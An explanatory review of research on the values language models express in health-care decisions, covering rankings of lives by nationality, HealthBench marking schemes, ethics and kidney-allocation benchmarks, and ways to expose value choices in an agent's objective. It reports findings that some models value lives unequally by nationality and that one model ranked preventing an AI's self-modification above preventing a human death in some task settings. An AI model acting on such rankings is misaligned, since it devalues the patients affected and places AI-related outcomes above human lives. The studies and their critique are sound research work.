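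Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar across seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions and after long passages of software code. None of these versions included a neutral option. But when Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey, changes such as reversing the order of the answers often shifted the results by more than the typical difference between human respondents from different countries.

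### The same choice in a different task

People rarely ask a model which state of the world it prefers. More often, a choice between outcomes comes up while the model is writing something for them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's preferences stay the same in that setting. They gave five models pairs of outcomes to choose between, both with no writing task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason for several hundred words before choosing.

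The 50 outcomes included preventing one death, or adding one year of life, in each of seven world regions. Others involved money, animals, the model's own survival, more power for AI systems, and world events such as nuclear war or a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Each model compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each setting, for a total of 122,500 choices.

Over all 50 outcomes, the rankings in different settings had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. That is reassuring only up to a point, because a list that contains both nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's has many easy comparisons. The human-life outcomes are much closer together, and most models reordered them more:

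| Model | Human-life rankings: average correlation | Human-life rankings: two least similar settings | Typical change in utility ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.59 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.80 | 0.42 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.68× |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.71 | 2.47× |

For the last column, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0, divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five settings, and then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The result was 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. It was about 1.89 for a human life compared with $1 million or $100 million, so the money a life was "worth" nearly doubled between the settings with the lowest and highest ratios.

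These are ratios of utilities, not numbers of lives from a logarithmic curve, so they can't be compared directly with the rate of ten Americans to one Japanese person. Some of the variation is probably noise, since the largest of five imperfect estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. In a related experiment, though, the task mattered much more than noise. Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rank countries on traits such as culture and democracy. Its choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons between task settings, but in only 10% of tests of reworded prompts and 5% of tests of the randomness setting.

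Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the human-life outcomes in nearly the same order in every setting, which is good evidence that the order was not an accident of one prompt. Yet its ratios changed more than any other model's. In the school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings, so a tester who used only the bare question would have missed this.

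Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question was the second most unusual of their five settings, after the Reddit post, so there is no obvious reason to treat its results as the model's real values and the others as distortions.

### Rankings from newer models

Models newer than GPT-4o also give consistent answers about whose lives to save. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They asked the models to choose between saving lives in different countries, of different religions and of different animal species, and between government policies. Utilities fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices, and 99% of those about religion.

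In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) cover more powerful models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. They rank countries by asking each model which country's growing influence it would welcome more and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. The model gives a brief reason and has to pick one country.

These rankings can't confirm or refute the older exchange rates. A person can distrust a government without thinking that its citizens' lives are worth less. The scores also measure something else. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the dashboard, uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means that the model picks one country about ten times as often as the other. It doesn't mean that the model would give up ten of anything for one of something else, because the questions contain no quantities. (The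 data files still have "exchange_rates" in their names.)

### Whether models act on their preferences

A consistent ranking would matter more if it affected what a model does. To test whether it does, Zhou and Ackerman had their seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models then judged pairs of entries with no information about what was at stake.

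The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have done better, since their entries won 77% of the time when the researchers told them how important it was to perform well. Their work did get worse when winning would fund something clearly harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

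The models didn't seem to work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. This is evidence against describing the rankings as goals, but weaker evidence about choices between people. Most of the outcomes were good, since three of the four groups consisted of lives saved. A doctor who would treat a child before an adult might write an equally good grant application to help either.

Results are more worrying for tasks that more closely resemble making a choice. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals of requests. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. A model that advises a charity on where to send money could therefore follow its ranking of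 countries, even if that ranking has no effect on how well it writes.

### How much the consistency proves

The main argument that the models have a stable valuation is that their choices are consistent. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce circular triples far more often. But choices can be consistent without expressing concern for anything. Someone forced to say which of two numbers is friendlier might answer very consistently without caring about either.

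The order in which models rank lives seems more reliable than the exchange rates. Several models rank lives by nationality, and their other choices of the same kind confirm the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also kept its order of regions across very different tasks. The size of the differences is much less certain because it depends on the curve, the setting and how sensitive the model is to numbers. GPT-4o's switch to complete neutrality also makes it uncertain whether even the order would affect a decision when the model could treat people equally.

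The weights people give to health states also change with how the question is asked, as Damschroder and colleagues found when they asked about paraplegia in two ways. Nobody concluded that the respondents had no values, so a change in a model's answers can't by itself show that the model has none.

When people's answers changed, researchers could find out why by listening to them think aloud or by measuring their fear of loss and correcting for it. With a model, it is less clear what to correct for, and asking for an explanation may not help much because the model's reasoning also changes with the setting. Trhlik and colleagues found that models writing a news article reached an answer about halfway through their reasoning, while models with no task reached one only in the last third.

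Taxpayers and patients have some claim to decide how a health service values illness, so it is worth arguing about which question best captures what they think. A hospital has no comparable reason to adopt GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities, however stable it is. Stability still matters to the hospital because one careful test could detect a fixed ranking, but could miss a ranking that appears only in some tasks and still affects a later decision.

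## Health care evaluations of language models

A hospital that wants to use a language model is more likely to look at its score on a health benchmark, a standard set of questions with a method for marking the answers, than to test how it ranks nationalities. The score depends partly on what the test's designers think a good answer is, even though it looks like a measure of medical skill alone.

Some health tests impose values through a marking scheme, so a model does well by answering as the authors think it should. The simulated transplant committee was tested this way, since the researchers marked its decisions by short-term survival. Other tests map a model's values by offering it a choice between actions that a good doctor could defend and recording which one it picks. The result describes the model without grading it, although the authors still decide which options to offer.

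### Points for a good answer

The best-known test that imposes values is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 and followed with HealthBench Professional in April 2026. Companies still report results on it for new models. (In September 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because of a misconfiguration.)

For each conversation about health, physicians write a list of criteria and give each one between −10 and +10 points. A language model then reads the answer and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each criterion:

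```
score = points for all criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points
```

The overall result is the average across conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that every conversation has equal weight, however many criteria it has.

Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight since he carried some boxes upstairs. An invented marking scheme and two invented answers might look like this:

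| Criterion | Points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to get urgent medical help | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | +6 | No | Yes |
| Explains possible causes in plain language | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Names one cause with unjustified confidence | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 14/20 = 0.70 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

Model A is ahead. If the physicians had set the penalty for overconfidence at −5, Model B would score 15/20, or 0.75, and come first. The order changes at −6, even though the answers stay the same and nobody disagrees about the medicine.

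The points also determine how much one virtue of an answer counts relative to another. An answer that tells the man to get help and does nothing else scores 0.5, and so does one that asks good questions and explains the causes but never mentions that he might need help urgently. Brock's complaint about the weight for needing glasses applies here too, because the physicians who chose the points might well reject treating these two answers as equally good if someone showed them the comparison.

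Dividing by the positive points makes the same failure count for less when a conversation's list has a higher total. If a longer list for another conversation adds up to 100 points, failing to recommend urgent help there lowers the score by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Conversations are also weighted equally, so a question about dandruff can affect a model's result as much as a question about a stroke.

### Difficult cases, long answers and paperwork

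*HealthBench Professional* tests language models on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that three or more physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each example. The researchers chose the examples partly for difficulty, so cases that were hard for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the pool of 15,079 candidates. This probably makes OpenAI's models look worse relative to competitors than a random sample would, because another company's model may struggle with different cases.

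OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for health professionals, gives more of the scoring rules. On a scale of 100, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. The penalty is meant to stop models from gaining points by writing longer answers, which can meet more criteria. When GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,300 more characters per answer, it gained 3.9 points before the penalty, which would remove up to 3.8 of them. That correction seems reasonable on average, but the penalty is the same whether the extra text is padding or a useful warning about side effects.

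The mixture of tasks matters as well. The table shows results for OpenAI's product for clinicians, for the GPT-5.4 model without that product, and for physicians who had unlimited time and web access but no AI:

| Type of task | Share of tasks | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on care | 48.8% | 51.0 | about 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 27.0% | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
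| Medical research | 14.9% | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians beat the physicians at all three types of task, so changing each type's share would not put the physicians ahead. But about 86% of its lead over GPT-5.4 on its own in these categories comes from writing and documentation. A hospital that wanted only advice on care would find the two systems tied.

Physicians did better on other tests. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese online consultations, physicians who had time to deliberate scored higher than the strongest language model. The tasks, models and criteria differ, so neither result refutes the other. But anyone who claims that AI now gives better medical answers than doctors needs to specify the marking scheme.

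### What the physicians agreed on

HealthBench also includes data on how physicians applied shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 186 physicians' 60,896 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians disagreed nearly two thirds as often as expected by chance.

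The model that grades the answers agrees with physicians about as well as another physician does. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement with other physicians in five of HealthBench's seven themes. The model is therefore a fair substitute for a typical physician, but physicians often disagree with each other. In the Chinese benchmark, physicians and GPT-5 agreed more on whether an answer did something bad than on whether it did something good (chance-corrected agreement of 0.92 and 0.77, respectively).

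Differences in leniency between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depends on the particular case. Missing information or ambiguity in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. This suggests that better-written cases would reduce disagreement a little, though missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

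Some disagreements among physicians probably reflect their values. Physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, and the HealthBench paper lists risk tolerance among the causes of disagreement. A doctor who has missed a heart attack and one who works in an overcrowded emergency department may differ on whether an answer was urgent enough, even if both know the same facts about chest pain.

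But all these figures concern whether an answer met a criterion. Nobody asked the physicians whether the criterion deserved its points. Two doctors could agree on every "yes" and "no" in the invented table and still disagree about whether an overconfident answer should lose 8 points or 5. The published agreement therefore can't show how disputed the weights are, though choosing them involves much of the ethical judgment.

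The criteria also contain value judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify each criterion as factual, procedural or normative, and the majority vote was normative for about 70% of them. The models' classifications agreed only moderately, and one model classified 91% as normative, so the exact share is uncertain.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who help define what "good" looks like. Their comments on answers become criteria for later tests. OpenAI describes no similar role for the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health every week. A patient might care more than a doctor about a plain explanation and less about whether the model hedged. People debating whether patients or the public should set the weights in a QALY have at least considered those who aren't health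 professionals.

Researchers also use criteria like these to train models. *Health-SCORE* turns them into a reward, then tests the trained model on criteria that physicians wrote separately, so that the model isn't graded on the criteria it was trained on. When the points are used as a reward, the choice between −8 and −5 changes how readily a model learns to sound certain when it talks to patients, as well as how models rank in the results.

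### Rare diseases and justice

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) set out to map models' values. They produced 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. In one, a 35-year-old woman with worsening leg stiffness asks for an experimental gene therapy. It might improve her walking, but nearly as many patients have suffered serious, irreversible harm as have improved. Giving her the therapy respects her autonomy, while advising against it follows the duty to do no harm (non-maleficence). Other cases involve beneficence (acting for the patient's good) or justice (sharing scarce resources fairly).

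Eleven models read the cases without these labels and could answer only A or B. The researchers calculated each value's win rate, the percentage of times a model picked that value when it was an option. Each case has one winning value and one losing value, so the average win rate is 50%. Justice had the highest win rate for every model, from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. The win rate for non-maleficence varied more, from 31% to 58%. When the choice was between autonomy and beneficence, the models consistently preferred autonomy.

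Zhao and colleagues also divided justice into four types and found that the models' choices mostly fell under equality (equal distribution of resources), with need much less common. They worry that models overlook how sick a patient is. Their definitions make this result harder to interpret. "Equality" covers whether a very expensive therapy, such as one costing $2 million a year, is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of the budget. A model that refuses such a therapy counts as favouring equality, though NICE might refuse it because the money would gain more QALYs elsewhere. "Need" covers the claims of other, sicker patients, so a choice based on need could also go against the patient in the case. The number of choices of each type also depends on how many cases offered that type.

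A win rate also doesn't show the cost at which a model's choice would change. Many people would refuse to pay $2 million for a drug that probably won't work but would pay $2,000 for it. The researchers didn't vary the cost within each case, so the 70% reflects both how much weight a model gives justice and how strong the argument for justice was in these cases.

### Committees, doctors and patients

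The models' choices were most closely associated with who was making the decision, with a Cramér's V of 0.504 (0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). The associations with the patient's ability to decide (0.206) and the patient's age (0.181) were weaker. The association with which model was answering was only 0.067 and could easily be due to chance.

For three GPT models, the researchers also estimated odds ratios relative to cases in which a committee decided:

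| Value chosen | Individual decides | Medical team decides |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.71 (3.41 to 9.56) | 3.72 (2.11 to 6.59) |
| Beneficence | 4.23 (1.57 to 11.40) | 3.46 (1.25 to 9.59) |
| Non-maleficence | 1.26 (0.57 to 2.81) | 1.83 (0.77 to 4.38) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If a model chose autonomy in 30% of committee cases, an odds ratio of 5.71 would mean it chose autonomy in about 71% of cases where an individual decided. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias and warn that models might reinforce whatever power a committee or doctor already has.

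But the cases also differed in which values the models could choose. Justice was an option in 119 cases, which the three GPT models answered 357 times in total. A committee decided in 108 of those cases, a medical team in 9 and an individual in 2, so the models could hardly ever choose justice when an individual was deciding. In committee cases, the alternative to autonomy was probably justice most of the time, and justice was the value the models chose most often. Autonomy may have done better in other cases because the alternatives were values the models were less likely to choose.

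Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance makes their estimate for justice unreliable, but it could also distort their estimates for autonomy and beneficence. A fairer test would change only "the committee" to "the patient" in each case. Until someone runs that test, the large effect could come from the prompt's mention of a committee or from the different dilemmas that committees face.

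Another doubt is that GPT-4.1, one of the 11 models tested, drafted all the cases. Language models playing a clinician and a bioethicist criticized the drafts, and another scored them. Six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds then reviewed the remaining cases. The cases may therefore reflect how GPT-4.1 writes ethical dilemmas. If it tends to make the argument for justice more persuasive than the alternatives, models trained on similar text could all pick justice for that reason.

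No doctors or patients answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether they would also put justice first. The researchers recommend repeating each question but don't describe swapping the order of the options, and order mattered a great deal when other researchers asked GPT-4o to compare lives. The agreement among 11 models is decent evidence of a shared tendency to choose the justice option in cases like these, but much weaker evidence that the models would ration care the same way on a real hospital committee.

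### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with human answers. They gave the models 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study, describing each patient only by age, drinks per day and number of dependents. In nine of the pairs, the patients differed in a single attribute. The models had to choose one patient from each pair, and each model went through the whole set 60 times.

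Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more, but only when nothing else differed. When age or drinking also differed, their choices no longer matched people's.

People have long disagreed about whether health care priorities should take a person's dependents into account. Dependents were part of Murray's case for age weights, while the UK's liver score leaves them out. Ignoring dependents is therefore consistent with an established position. Dickerson and colleagues nevertheless measure models' agreement with the majority, then try to increase it by fine-tuning the models on people's decisions. This uses a test that describes values to impose the majority's values on the models.

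The other main finding is that the models' answers varied less than people's. Across all 14 pairs, 17.31% of human choices went against the majority of people. The share of a model's choices that went against its own usual answer ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers conclude that models hide reasonable disagreement.

The human figure reflects disagreement among different people, while the model's figure comes from one model's repeated answers. A single person who answered the questions 60 times might be just as consistent. The difference still matters if many hospitals use the same model. Where 17% of people would give the kidney to the older patient, a model that always picks the younger one would never do so at any of those hospitals.

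Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models express indecision, for example by flipping a coin. People used this option, but the models rarely did. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models use it more, though still not quite as people do. Since their behaviour changed so easily, the models may simply have had a habit of giving definite answers, which companies may have encouraged because users find such answers helpful. The models' rare use of the option doesn't show that they had a strong view about every pair.

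Consistency checks can help identify unreliable answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked models to compare pairs of homeless households or emergency patients and built priority lists from the answers. They checked each run for contradictions, in the form of circular triples like those that Mazeika and colleagues counted, and measured how much the list changed between runs. With many people to rank, the score for contradictions is approximately

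```
consistency = 1 − 4 × share of triples that are circular
```

Random answers make a quarter of triples circular and score 0, while a model with 5% circular triples scores 0.8. Llama always had the fewest contradictions, but Qwen's lists changed least between runs, so a hospital that checked only for contradictions might choose a different model from one that checked only for changes between runs. Pokharel and colleagues add that neither check can detect a perfectly consistent bias. A model that put every drinker last every time would pass both.

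### Responsible, but with an equal chance

Drinking is also central to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour. Patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly, and either stopped or continued after the diagnosis. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They asked the models whether Patient B was responsible for the behaviour, for the disease and for losing the transplant. They also asked whether the kidney should go to Patient A, to Patient B or to one of them chosen at random.

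People and the models rated responsibility for the behaviour almost equally, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. Most people then gave the kidney to Patient A, while the models overwhelmingly chose at random, with the explanation that deciding by behaviour would be unfair. Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgment and consequence.

Hardly anyone denies that people are responsible for their drinking, so the close match in the averages is less impressive than it looks. On the harder questions about the disease and the lost transplant, models with extended reasoning still gave ratings close to people's, but models without it gave lower ones. Both types of model were also much less willing to call Patient B "at fault" for losing the kidney than "responsible" for it, while people made no comparable distinction. At least some of the models' moral judgments therefore depend on which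 word the question uses.

The models don't contradict themselves, although the word "gap" could also suggest that they do. Someone can think a smoker is responsible for smoking and still believe that a hospital should never ration treatment by blame. Reasonable evidence suggests that the models' answers express such a principle. The pattern held for lung cancer and hip replacement as well as kidneys, although the researchers had human answers only for kidneys. Extended reasoning moved most models closer to people on responsibility but no closer on who should get the kidney. The models also lowered their ratings more than people did when Patient B had no access to information about the risks, which fits a consistent view that blame requires knowledge.

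The two kidney studies, which share three authors, seem to contradict each other. In the first, models favoured lighter drinkers and rarely used a coin flip when they could. In the second, models did not count drinking against a patient and chose at random. The studies tested partly different models, which may explain some of the contradiction, but the wording probably explains more. The first study listed drinks per day beside age, like any other fact about a patient. The second described a patient who loses a treatment "on the basis of Patient B's negative attribute" and asked whether that was fair, which makes the choice sound like discrimination. It also told the models to answer as participants in a study.

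Hosseini and colleagues repeated their questions one at a time, with no memory of earlier answers, and got much the same results, so the models weren't simply trying to be consistent with what they had already said about blame. Asking the questions separately doesn't remove the effect of how the scenario describes the patients. A model might rank drinkers lower when a transplant unit gives it a table of ages and drinking habits, but firmly say no when asked whether drinking should count.

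## Ways to expose and contest value judgments in an AI system's objective

A hospital that uses a model to rank transplant patients has to decide whether drinking should lower a patient's rank. Economists make similar decisions when they design a measure. The official US unemployment rate leaves out people under 16, people in prison and people who aren't looking for work. In *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?*, Schroeder suspects that some of these exclusions reflect an ethical view about who has a claim to a job.

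Schroeder describes two opposite attitudes to building ethical values into a measure. Minimalists keep them out wherever they can and leave them to whoever makes the decision, while maximalists would ideally include every value that matters to the decision. Williams's case for putting numbers on ethical slogans is maximalist. Murray's team took the minimalist side when it dropped age weights and discounting from the DALY. In 1996 Murray had held a middle view, that the DALY should include a value if many people hold it after deliberation and good reasons support it.

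### Values that users can undo

Schroeder thinks Murray's test overlooks whether users of a measure can undo a value choice built into it. Someone who has DALYs without age weights can estimate the weighted figures, because the ages at which most diseases occur are well known. Schroeder calls such values user-assessable. Users can't undo a choice of life expectancy without separate figures for each age, sex and country. In 2004, Arnesen and Kapiriri recalculated the Global Burden of Disease results with other age weights and discount rates, but couldn't test other life expectancies because they lacked this detailed data.

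Schroeder concludes that economists should often stay neutral on values that users can add later, even popular ones. But they should take a position, even a disputed one, on values that are fixed, because users can't change those afterward. Concern for equality is usually fixed, since users can't tell from a total number of QALYs who gained them. He therefore suggests that the main results of QALY and DALY studies give extra weight to the health of disadvantaged people, with the conventional totals alongside. He leaves open which version of equality to use, and thinks economists, philosophers, officials and especially the public should work it out.

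The distinction applies differently to an AI system's objective than to a published table, because if an agent acts directly on its score, nobody can adjust the score first. Every value in the objective is then fixed. Minimalism still suits the part of the system that predicts outcomes, such as how many people will die at each age under each plan, but the objective has to take a position on everything the decision depends on. If the designers store the predictions separately, other people can at least rescore the plans with different values.

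The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has proposed a procedure for claims that mix fact and value, such as "economic growth improves wellbeing". Researchers can't test this claim without deciding what wellbeing is. Under her procedure, they state the values they have assumed, then check whether the finding is still true under the other views that people seriously hold. They need to consult the people concerned only if it isn't. The claim about growth would probably need consultation, because Kahneman and Deaton found in 2010 that high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional wellbeing.

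For the consultation, Alexandrova suggests deliberative polls, in which researchers, officials and people the measure will affect discuss the options together. She and Fabian later tried a more direct method: they worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to develop a concept of thriving.

In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge objects that this assumes scientists can build a sound numerical scale around whatever values people hold. On a sound scale, equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in the thing measured. Older earthquake scales ranked shaking by effects that residents cared about, such as general panic, but the steps between levels had no consistent size. Seismologists got a sound scale only by redefining an earthquake's size by what happens at its source, and that measure was of little use for mapping which places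 were in danger.

This is a problem for QALYs, because adding them up assumes that a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as one from 0.7 to 0.9. Public approval of the weights wouldn't make that true. But Ohnesorge's example also partly supports Alexandrova. Seismologists eventually returned to the older kind of scale to help reduce earthquake damage, because officials deciding where to strengthen buildings need to know what the shaking does there. An agent's objective also exists to guide decisions, so fitting what people care about seems more important.

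### Seven places to look

Stating the assumptions is harder in an AI system than in a journal article, because they are spread across the code, the data and the training settings:

| Choice | Where it sits in an AI system | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | The target variable, or the terms of the reward function | Score two plans that differ only in something people care about, such as pain |
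| Weights | Numbers in the reward function, points in a marking scheme, or comparisons used in training | Work out the exchange rates, such as how many false alarms cancel out one prevented death |
| Baseline | The life table, or the simulated world without the programme | Substitute another baseline and compare what a death counts for at each age |
| Time horizon | The length of a simulation, or the point at which a prediction stops | Extend it and see who moves up the ranking |
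| Discount factor | Often a training setting outside the reward function | Convert it to a yearly rate, then run the system without discounting |
| Aggregation | The step that adds or averages results across people | Break the results down by group, in good conditions and in a crisis |
| Decision rule | The code that turns scores into actions | Present near-ties and see whether the system acts, picks at random or asks someone |

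The discount factor is easy to miss. A learning agent typically multiplies a future reward by this factor once for every step until the reward arrives. If each step is a week, as it was in ARMMAN's programme, a factor of 0.99 gives a reward a year away only 0.99^52, or about 0.59, of the weight of an immediate one, even though 0.99 looks close to no discounting. To match a rate of 3% a year, the factor needs to be about 0.9994. A programmer might choose 0.99 because an endless sum of undiscounted rewards has no finite total, which is much like Carol's reason for discounting the vaccine programme.

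The way welfare is aggregated can also change with circumstances. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first in normal times but try to save the most lives in a disaster. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) shows that a simple switch between these rules can be inconsistent. Suppose a ventilator would raise a weak patient's chance of survival from 20% to 30%, or a strong patient's from 50% to 75%. Maximizing the average would mean giving it to the strong patient, while protecting the worst-off would mean giving it to the weak one.

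Suppose an agent has to maximize the average when welfare is below 0.4, which counts as a crisis, and protect the worst-off otherwise. If it assumes a crisis, the strong patient gets the ventilator and average survival is 0.475, so there is no crisis. If it assumes normal times, the weak patient gets the ventilator and welfare, measured by the worst-off patient, is 0.30, so there is a crisis.

Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting concern for the worst-off rise gradually with welfare. One of their formulas is:

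```
welfare = average / (1 + average − lowest)

ventilator to the strong patient:   0.475 / (1 + 0.475 − 0.20) = 0.373
ventilator to the weak patient:     0.400 / (1 + 0.400 − 0.30) = 0.364
```

The agent narrowly favors the strong patient. If all four survival chances were a fifth higher, the two options would tie, and if they were higher still, the agent would give the ventilator to the weak patient. A tester who tried this agent only in good conditions would see it protect the weakest patients and not learn that it stops doing so in a disaster.

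### Three programmes and two assumptions

Suppose an agent can fund one of three programmes that cost the same. Programme A prevents 10 deaths at age 1, each of which would take away 79 years of life. Programme B prevents 18 deaths at age 40, with 40 years lost to each. Programme C relieves 60 people of a chronic condition for 40 years. The agent counts healthy years, so it needs a disability weight for the condition and a discount rate:

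| Discount rate | Weight for C's condition | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 790 | 720 | 600 | A |
| 3% | 0.25 | 302 | 419 | 349 | B |
| 0% | 0.35 | 790 | 720 | 840 | C |
| 3% | 0.35 | 302 | 419 | 489 | C |

At a 3% discount rate, 79 years count as about 30.2 and 40 years as about 23.3. Each programme ranks first in at least one row, even though the programmes' effects are the same in every row.

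Finding the points at which the winner changes is more informative. B overtakes A at a discount rate of only about 0.5%. The benefits of B and C both last 40 years, so discounting affects them equally, and C beats B at any rate if its weight is above 0.30 (18/60). C also beats A without discounting if the weight is above about 0.33 (790/2,400), and discounting lowers that threshold. So if everyone accepts a weight of at least 0.35, they don't need to agree on a discount rate. If they all think the weight is below 0.30, the choice is between A and B and depends on the discount rate.

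Other choices can also change the result. Without discounting, B wins under the local life table if one-year-olds in the country where A's children live can expect fewer than 72 more years. With a 20-year horizon and a weight of 0.25, B scores 360, C scores 300 and A scores 200. An agent that counted deaths prevented would also choose B, while one that counted people helped would choose C. One that gave priority to whoever stood to lose the most would choose A at any discount rate.

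An agent could report such reversals before it spends anything. It would calculate the result with its default assumptions, recalculate it over a range that people have agreed on in advance, and stop if the winner changes. The report could be short:

```
Recommended:      A (790 healthy years, against 720 for B and 600 for C)
Assumed:          no discounting; weight of 0.25 for C's condition
Changes to B if:  the discount rate is above about 0.5%
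Changes to C if:  the weight is above about 0.33, at any discount rate
Status:           waiting for a decision on both assumptions
```

Rescoring plans under a different objective is easy with three fixed programmes but harder when an agent has searched through thousands of plans. Someone could rescore the policies that the malaria agents tested, but those agents had concentrated on policies with a low cost per DALY. The best policy under another objective may be one they never tried, so the designers would have to run the search again for each important alternative objective.

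Reports like this might also slow decisions down. Narayanan and colleagues observe that an apparently data-driven formula lets officials agree without endless debate, since no committee wants to decide how large a penalty drinkers should get. A list of reversals would make agreement somewhat harder to reach. But it can also shorten a debate, because people can ignore disagreements that don't change the decision. In urgent cases, an institution could use a default it had named in advance and review it afterwards.

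### Documenting the reward

A report on one decision doesn't explain how the default came about. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that designers would update for as long as a system is in use. They regard the choice of what to optimize as a political decision. Their template has six parts, covering basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the people and institutions affected, the technical design, evaluation and maintenance.

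Several entries would expose choices from the table above. Designers state the planning horizon and explain where each quantity in the reward came from. If they combined several terms into one score, they explain how they chose the scaling. They also list "oversight metrics", which are quantities that somebody should monitor but the reward omits, and explain why they were omitted. A changelog records each revision and what prompted it. David would have to write that he copied his 3% from a textbook, and a reader would see that nobody had defended the number.

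For the liver score, NHSBT could have listed recipients' age as an oversight metric and committed to a review if young adults' share of offers fell below a set level. Without such a commitment, documentation may achieve little. A patient group understood the five-year limit well enough to object to it in 2015, but the scheme went ahead.

Gilbert and colleagues also suggest comparing how a system behaves under different specifications, but their examples change what the system observes and does, not its reward. Adding alternative rewards would turn the document into a sensitivity analysis. A model trained on people's preferences is harder to document because its reward may have no readable terms. Designers can describe who supplied the preferences, but to find out what the model learned, they would need tests that map its values.

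### Keeping several scores apart

Another approach is to keep the scores separate. York Health Economics Consortium's *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a discussion from April 2026, describes a method that estimates a treatment's effects on both total health and health inequality. A full version accounts for differences between social groups at every stage, from who falls ill to who takes the treatment and how well it works. A simpler version assumes that the treatment works equally well for everyone. NICE recommends the method, and China's 2025 guidelines encourage it.

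Hayden Holmes explains that a politician can't learn from the method how much health a given reduction in inequality is worth. If one programme gains 1,000 QALYs but widens the gap between rich and poor, and another gains 900 and narrows it, an official sees both facts and has to choose. ICER does something similar on a smaller scale when it reports evLYs beside QALYs.

An agent with separate scores can safely reject any plan that is worse than another on one score and no better on the rest. This rule may reject few plans. Each of the three programmes above does better than each of the others on deaths prevented, years of life saved or people relieved of illness, so the agent would have to pass all three to a person. The more scores the designers add, the fewer plans the rule can reject.

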